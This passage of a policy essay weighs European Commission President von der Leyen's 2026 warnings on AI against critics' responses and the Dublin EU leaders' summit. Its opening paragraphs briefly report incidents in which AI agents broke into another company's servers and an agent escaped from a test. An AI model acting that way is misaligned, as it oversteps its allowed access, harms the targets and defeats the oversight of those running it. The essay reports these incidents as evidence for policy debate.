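The incidents make the biggest difference. In 2025 her listeners had to trust people who were raising money. In 2026 they could read Hugging Face's disclosure and METR's investigation, neither of which came from a company with a frontier model to sell. The executives had also moved from forecasting near-human AI to calling for a slowdown. Such forecasts attract investors, whereas a slowdown could reduce the companies' sales, so the call for one deserves somewhat more weight. It still doesn't deserve full weight, because a slowdown that everyone has to observe would also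 protect the companies already ahead.

The incidents support von der Leyen's warning about hacking better than her warning about self-improvement. Agents broke into another company's servers, which is direct evidence of what AI can do for hackers. But an agent can escape from a test without making its successor any more capable, so the incidents don't show that models are improving themselves. For that danger, she still relied largely on what the companies told her.

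The Commission has interests too. Europe has few frontier developers, so slower frontier development would do it little harm and might give Mistral time to catch up. If the critics discount Amodei's statements because of his interests, they should also slightly discount von der Leyen's support for pacing, though probably less than his statements, because she is not selling a model.

### How critics and supporters judged the speech

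Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, told Soares and Jahangir that she was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". She also complained that the EU says it needs its own infrastructure but acts as if it can advance only through the big technology companies. Her first objection repeats the scientists' complaint of 2025, and she is right about the wording. But von der Leyen's use of Amodei's phrase doesn't show that the warning is wrong, and anyone who dismisses it also has to account for the break-ins.

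Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying in Brussels, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had, in his view, worked with the technology industry to deregulate. He was referring to the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Omnibus did not change the timetable for frontier models, but the delay affects people such as job applicants whom an unfair system rejects in 2027.

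Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute was pleased by how directly von der Leyen had spoken about cyberattacks, autonomous agents and self-improving systems. But he thought Brussels still had to set red lines, have outsiders evaluate the strongest models, and explain how Europe would respond if nobody could show that people could control a system. The AI Act gives the Commission some of the powers it would need to respond this way, but von der Leyen did not say when she would use them.

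Nicole Lemke, a researcher at interface, a think tank, thought that inviting the laboratories would signal that Europe wanted a role in governing frontier AI. She agreed that Europe doesn't need to win the race to build the largest models, but warned that frontier expertise compounds, including the ability to evaluate AI systems. Europe therefore needs enough technical expertise of its own. This is a good objection to the printing-press comparison, because a regulator that has to judge whether a model is safe needs staff who understand how models are built.

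Members of the European Parliament were divided, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe. That makes it hard for the EU to slow them down, but not impossible, because companies must obey EU law to sell their models in Europe.

### From Strasbourg to Dublin

The Commission has done more practical work on hacking than on pacing. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Henna Virkkunen promised rules on which European organisations should get access to advanced models for cybersecurity, and on what terms. She also promised a secure platform for testing the models' cyber abilities by the end of 2026. These tests would give the Commission some evidence that does not come from a company's chief executive, but the platform is meant to show how defenders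 can use the models safely, not whether the models stay under control.

On 13 November 2026 the heads of the 27 EU governments met in Dublin for their first summit devoted to AI. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, said in The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026) that they would discuss how to strengthen Europe's competitiveness and "AI sovereignty" and contribute to international governance. They invited Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, two outsiders with nearly opposite views on extreme risk from AI.

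The leaders mainly discussed Mensch's subject, keeping up with the United States and China, according to cash.ch's *Von der Leyen*, although they also heard Hinton speak on safety. Mensch's staff told AFP that he had said Europe had all the technology and talent it needed to lead the AI race but lacked speed, money and coordination (Boursorama, *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA*, 2026). Emmanuel Macron wanted governments to give European companies their first big contracts. Von der Leyen called for faster use of AI and estimated that technological sovereignty would require at least €500 billion, from private investors as well as the EU budget.

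Wanting faster use of existing AI is consistent with wanting slower development of the most powerful models. A hospital can adopt a system that reads X-rays while OpenAI delays its next model. A slowdown is harder to reconcile with Mensch's ambition to lead the race, because somebody would have to decide whether it applied to Mistral. Press accounts of the summit do not suggest that the leaders settled this.

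Estonia and Finland asked the EU to set up a common arrangement for responding to serious AI incidents. Three years earlier, von der Leyen had hoped everyone would soon have systems for dealing with problems quickly. The AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to report such incidents, but a government cannot learn from a report who should disconnect an agent that is attacking a power company in another country.

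The agenda included present harms. According to the Greek site InfoCom, the preparatory note for the summit listed discrimination, privacy, disinformation and threats to essential services. The leaders also discussed children's rights and the concentration of market power, and Costa told them the public would trust AI only under clear oversight. The subjects Vestager had put first in 2023 thus appeared alongside Hinton's warnings, and neither seems to have displaced the other. Nobody had expected major decisions from an informal meeting, but von der Leyen left it promising a financing proposal within weeks. There was no comparable commitment on either present harms or Hinton's warnings.

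Her meeting with the frontier laboratories is harder to trace. AFP's account of Dublin describes the debate on risks but does not mention the meeting. It may not have taken place by then, or the Commission may have held it with little publicity.

The plans for industry moved faster. The Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its envoy for industrial AI in June, and he delivered a plan with ten initiatives after the Dublin summit. StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri* reports that one of them would raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%. Snabe also added robotics to the five sectors in von der Leyen's speech, and recommended simplifying rules and certifying AI models. Certification could strengthen safety checks or replace them with a label, depending on who does the testing.

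In a later video message to the Adopt AI Summit, von der Leyen said that the biggest obstacle would be how societies adapt and that people must stay in control of AI, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that EU leaders plan to return to the subject on 5 February 2027 in Alden Biesen, Belgium. They also plan to make AI's effects on society the main theme of a social summit later that year.
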